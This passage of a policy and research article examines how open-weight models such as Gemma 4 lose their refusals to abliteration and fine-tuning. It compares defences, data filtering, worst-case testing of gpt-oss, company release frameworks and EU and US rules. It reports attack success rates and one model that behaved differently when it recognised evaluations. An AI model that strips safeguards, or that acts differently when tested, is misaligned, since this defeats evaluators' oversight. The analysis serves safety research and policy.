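| INSEP | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.799 |
| Booster, built against harmful fine-tuning | 0.699 | 0.483 | 0.552 | 0.474 |
| ART, which trains against abliteration | 0.667 | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.556 |
| None | 0.660 | 0.376 | 0.470 | 0.469 |
| Rerouting of harmful activations | 0.648 | 0.766 | 0.459 | 0.563 |
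| ReFAT | 0.512 | 0.436 | 0.292 | 0.391 |
| Training with disturbed activations | 0.473 | 0.087 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal | 0.083 | 0.557 | 0.419 | 0.378 |

Without any defence, Gemma 2 2B scored highest of the eight models. This fits Young's finding that direction-based edits left more refusals in Gemma than in Qwen. Gemma's normalisation step may again partly explain the result.

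Four of the six earlier defences left Gemma worse off than no defence at all. In the most extreme case, AMRA, Gemma's harm rating after the attacks was only 0.007, but just 17% of its answers addressed the question. ReFAT, which had looked very effective on Llama-3-8B, scored below no defence on five of the eight models. Its original test used different models, attacks and measures, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

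Brugere and colleagues invented INSEP, the top-ranked method, so their comparison calls for caution. Default settings may also have put its rivals at a disadvantage. When the team searched for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best rival's score rose to 0.763, much closer to INSEP's but still below it. The attackers' prompts largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and nobody tested an attack that searches for a new direction on the defended model. The team says INSEP makes attacks harder and doesn't claim that it makes them impossible.

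### When the attacker uses another method

Each of these defences is designed for an attacker who uses a particular method. Kuo and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker uses a different one. They protected Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM or TAR, both built to resist fine-tuning, and then abliterated it. The table shows attack success before and after abliteration on three sets of harmful prompts.

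| Prompts | No defence: before → after | SEAM: before → after | TAR: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the unattacked model better at refusing but gave it almost no protection against attacks. TAR protected the model considerably more, although it made the unattacked model worse at refusing HarmBench requests.

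The exact figures are uncertain. Another table by Kuo and colleagues, which should repeat the TAR results, gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Young summarises the paper as finding 79% to 98% success against models with fine-tuning defences and 99% without a defence. That range doesn't match the main table and may come from another version of the paper or a different experiment. In all the versions, the defences gave much less protection against abliteration than their names suggest.

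The measurement favors the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a prompt as a success if any version worked. Someone who publishes an altered model has to choose one version. When the team used separate prompts to pick the most promising version, its success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. Trying ten versions achieved, on average, 85% of the full search's success rate.

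TAR and SEAM failed against abliteration because they prepare a model for an attacker who makes many small changes to reduce its error on harmful examples. Abliteration makes no such changes. It needs only a usable refusal direction and the harmful knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining, and these defences didn't reliably remove either.

Kuo and colleagues responded by adding abliteration to the training, a method they called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Combined with an existing defence, ART cut the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two together by 10% to 20%. When Brugere and colleagues used ART on its own, Gemma 2 2B's score rose only from 0.660 to 0.667.

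A defence against ablation may also not stop an attacker who switches methods. Brugere and colleagues didn't test INSEP against harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. Decoys and similar methods are also vulnerable in principle to the optimisation-based edit, because it doesn't rely on an estimate of the refusal direction that they could mislead. Young recommends testing them against this edit, which is especially relevant to Gemma because it removed almost all of Gemma 4's refusals.

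### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All the defences so far leave the model's knowledge largely in place and try to control whether the model shares it. A developer can instead remove text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. If the model never learned the subject, removing its refusals reveals much less.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that kind of text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences did. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

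OpenAI used a similar measure for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The filter doesn't protect the refusals themselves. The developer of the optimisation-based edit reports that it works on the smaller gpt-oss model, though nobody has independently checked this.

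The main objection is that someone can supply the missing knowledge later. A user can paste a document into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. An attacker with enough suitable text could also train the model further on it. Supplying the material is harder than removing a refusal direction, because the attacker has to find it and know that it is correct. But a more capable model can do more with a document it has never seen, so the protection may be weaker for a model like Gemma 4 31B than for the small models in the experiment.

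Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than others. A model can be a good general assistant without most of the specialist literature on pathogens. But malicious code uses the same skills as ordinary programming, and harassment needs no special knowledge.

Pretraining data might also affect how firmly a model refuses. Young cites an experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version with the most thorough "safety pretraining", which builds in safety during pretraining, resisted abliteration best. This is weak evidence about Gemma because it comes from one small model, and Gemma models now reach 31 billion parameters.

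Google has described its filtering of Gemma's training data only in general terms. It doesn't present the filtering as a way to keep a whole field of knowledge out of the model in case someone later alters it, and it hasn't described training Gemma to withstand abliteration.

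## What does this mean for companies that keep their best models closed?

Google, OpenAI and Meta all sell access to their strongest models and publish the weights of some of their other models. The table lists one leading closed model from each company and its October 2026 score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. The scores come from the Hindustan Times article *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*.

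| Company | Closed model | Index score | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | Gemma, up to 31B parameters |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B (August 2025) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Muse Glimmer, 30B (August 2026); Muse Spark Open, 816B (October 2026) |

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and in August it released open weights only for the much smaller Muse Glimmer. But on 15 October it released Muse Spark's weights too, as announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). These are the weights of version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta still keeps Muse Wonder, which it released on 12 October, closed.

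Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models closed, because open releases let rivals copy and adapt their core technology (Fortune, 2025). Fortune noted that Mark Zuckerberg had once said Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models, but the company now plans to sell the best versions of Muse Wonder directly to businesses (The Irish Times, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision to keep a model closed is about safety.

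### What stays on the company's servers

Refusals are only one of the safeguards around a hosted model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, also lists classifiers that screen requests and answers, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging, none of which comes with downloaded weights.

A safety judgement about a hosted model therefore doesn't carry over to its weights. In its report on the original, closed Muse Spark, Meta concluded that its "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Anyone who runs Muse Spark Open on their own machines can leave out the deployment safeguards. Meta gave the open version additional safety training and evaluated it again before release.

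A company also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If Google discovered a dangerous ability in Gemini, it could restrict the model that day. With Gemma, it could only publish a safer version, and people could keep using the old one.

So before it publishes the weights, the company has to consider what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Gemma 4 31B lost almost all its refusals in Young's tests, which shows that the shipped model's behavior can be a misleading guide to how the model will behave after it is modified.

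### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to answer this question by fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It kept the fine-tuned models private. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier reports, such as the first Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report, estimated the harm from open models by how often they refused unsafe prompts. They object that this measures only the released version.

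The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than someone who runs an abliteration tool, which only exposes what a model can already do. The team rewarded the model for answering unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering general ability. It also trained the model to be more capable in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges.

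A released model's test scores can understate what it can do after fine-tuning. On one biology test, a set of free-text questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

The team compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which was one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, and with three open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

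| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Free-text threat questions | Worse | No clear difference from the other three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

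On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from using a browser. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology data used to train gpt-oss, but this had little visible effect on its biology scores.

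The training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but by less than the uncertainty in the measurement, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated networks, all the models failed every task unless the team gave them hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

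OpenAI's internal threshold for serious concern is "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of that result.

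The comparison with other open models was probably too tough on gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so it compared the worst version of gpt-oss with the ordinary versions of its rivals. The estimate of what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the real task. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI also ran the study itself and wanted to release the model, although it consulted outside groups, including SecureBio.

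### What Meta and Google do before a release

Version 2 of Meta's framework includes a similar test. It classifies models as critical, high, or moderate or lower risk, and Meta may release a model above the lowest level only if safeguards bring its risk down to that level. When considering an open release, Meta commits to training the model further in the dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It also assumes that attackers can change the model's behaviour through further training.

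For cybersecurity, testing starts with simple hacking challenges. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each and counts a success if any attempt works. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

This reaches 75% when p is about 13%. A model that stays below 75% in every category counts as moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category provisionally counts as high until Meta has tested it on harder, more realistic attacks, such as breaking into a network of several machines without setting off standard alarms.

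The rules for biology fit open weights less well. For a model above the lowest level, Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on a set of biological questions, and at least 40% under a range of typical attacks. Typical attacks on a hosted model are mostly clever prompts, but with open weights they also include abliteration. The edited Gemma 4 refused only 0.6% of Young's prompts, which suggests that 40% could be hard to reach, although the prompts were different. Few open models in this category would be likely to pass if Meta counted weight edits among the attacks, and if it didn't, the criterion would be of little use for judging an open release. The framework mentions attackers who train a model further, but abliteration needs no training.

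Meta says Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Those thresholds may differ from the ones in version 2. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later, so people could download the weights before they could read the full report. In August, Meta had said it would give its independent board of directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

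Any such test also depends on the model showing its real abilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the original Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found in a follow-up that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

Google's safety results for Gemma 4 and its reply to the press about abliteration don't show whether it tests Gemma with the refusals removed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company adds safeguards. For Gemma, those levels would be informative only if Google measured the model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Google may well do this internally, but outsiders can't check.

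### Do refusals in open weights still help?

People who favour open releases can reasonably argue that most users never alter a model. Altered copies probably make up only a small share of Gemma's downloads. Everyone else gets the model with its refusals, including customers of apps built on Gemma, who can't replace the model. Someone who impulsively asks an unaltered Gemma model for something harmful will usually get a refusal and may give up.

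The small share of users who run altered copies includes most of the people a safeguard is meant to stop. According to The Irish Times, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safety features once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

Refusals therefore probably prevent a good deal of casual misuse, and companies have good reason to train them carefully. But they are weak evidence that a model is safe from the worst misuse, where a few determined people account for most of the danger. A company deciding whether to release a model can't rely on refusals to prevent its use for biological weapons.

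### Does the added risk stay small?

The other main argument for release concerns marginal risk, the harm a new model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If several open models already answer a question roughly as well, releasing another makes little difference. OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more for gpt-oss because it can't intervene after publishing the weights.

OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from a hosted model through jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. That is a fair upper limit, but an attacker on a hosted service also risks detection and a ban. An open model with the same ability as a closed one would therefore be more useful to criminals, and the comparison with o3 understates the difference.

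Small increases in dangerous ability can also add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that open models score 60 on a scale of dangerous ability, that serious harm begins at 100, and that each new release scores 5 points higher than the last. Every release could pass a test based only on how much it adds, and the eighth would reach 100. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

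How long the marginal-risk argument can hold depends on the gap between open and closed models. Open models have caught up with leading closed ones within 6 to 12 months, according to The Irish Times. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If the past pattern holds, an open model with comparable abilities would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and an open model that catches up on general tests may not catch up in hacking.

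A company can quickly close the gap between its open and closed models by publishing a closed model's weights, as Meta did. On 10 August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported a score of 35 for Glimmer and 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Nine weeks later, Meta published the weights of 1.2. The August scores can't be compared with October's because Artificial Analysis revised its index in between, but anyone can now download and alter the model that was Meta's flagship in the summer.

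Muse Spark Open is harder to run than Gemma. It needs two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, while the compressed Gemma 4 31B fits in 19.2 gigabytes. Most individuals can't run Muse Spark Open on their own hardware, but a well-funded group can, and several companies rent out access to it.

OpenAI had good evidence for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. That evidence doesn't support releasing a stronger model a year later, because both the models and the standard of comparison have changed. Outsiders can't make the comparison for Gemma 4 from the published evidence.

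### What the public gains from open weights

A company that held back every model with some dangerous ability would also hold back real benefits. Much of the research on how refusal works needs access to a model's internal activations, which outsiders can't get from hosted models. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction because Google, Meta and others had published their weights, and the defences against abliteration depend on the same access. Meta also says in its framework that independent inspection of open models could improve the measurement of risk.

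Security teams can use open models too. According to Meta's framework, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. If a model reaches Meta's cybersecurity threshold, the company plans to study which side gains more and to consider giving defenders access that others don't have. A company can limit access this way if it hosts the model. If it publishes the weights, both sides get the same model on the same day, and defenders have to find and fix the flaws before attackers use them.

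In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues more broadly that safety depends on a balance of power, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is dangerous, however benevolent they seem. This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe to publish. Meta itself keeps Muse Wonder closed. In practice, all three companies already accept that some models should stay on their servers, and they disagree with their critics mainly about which ones.

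### Who answers for an altered model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document how they made them, among other things. Article 53 exempts genuinely open-source models from some of the documentation, but a model that poses a systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence, as TechCentral.ie explains. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence fits the exemption better than the terms of earlier Gemma generations, which restricted use, or those of Muse Spark Open, which limit commercial use.

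Someone who alters a model can become its provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested, as a rough test, that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Google trained the first Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be roughly 2 trillion tokens of further training. The fine-tuning runs that removed Gemma's refusals used about a hundred harmful examples, and abliteration uses no training at all. Under this test, almost nobody who removes Gemma's refusals takes on a provider's duties.

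Google remains the provider of the original model, but the AI Act doesn't make it responsible for what other people do to a copy. A person who commits a crime with an altered model is still liable under ordinary criminal law. The gap is in how the law covers people who make and share altered versions. The Act is therefore strongest in regulating the original developer before release, and mainly when the model counts as a systemic risk. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for such providers.

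### US policy at the end of 2026

American policy treats open models more leniently than closed ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the government access to certain AI models for review in the 30 days before release. In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for the tests, which are voluntary. People familiar with the framework told reporters that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also report the exemption. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its exact wording is unknown.

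From a safety point of view, this exemption is backwards, because review before release matters most for a model that the company can't withdraw afterwards. It makes more sense if officials assumed that open models were too weak to need testing. Xinhua reports that an exempt open model could still face review later if its abilities jumped. But if the jump became clear only after publication, review would come too late to keep the weights private.

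The administration still held this position on 24 November, when a White House official told Reuters that its policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. It values them as a cheaper alternative for start-ups, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions", and companies including Microsoft and Palantir signed it. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. Both sides have money at stake, since open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips and compete with the models Anthropic sells access to.

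Much of the American support for open-weight models comes from competition with China. Chinese companies dominate the field, and US businesses use their models because they are cheap and good enough. A limit on American releases would leave those models available, and people have altered Qwen at least as often as Llama. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's limits would do much about models as capable as those Chinese companies already publish, but a weaker reason for an American company to be the first to publish something more dangerous.

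Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials had also discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the models themselves. Export controls have the same problem as a recall. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that the controls can work only if governments apply them at the right points. For the weights themselves, the last such point is the developer's decision to release them.
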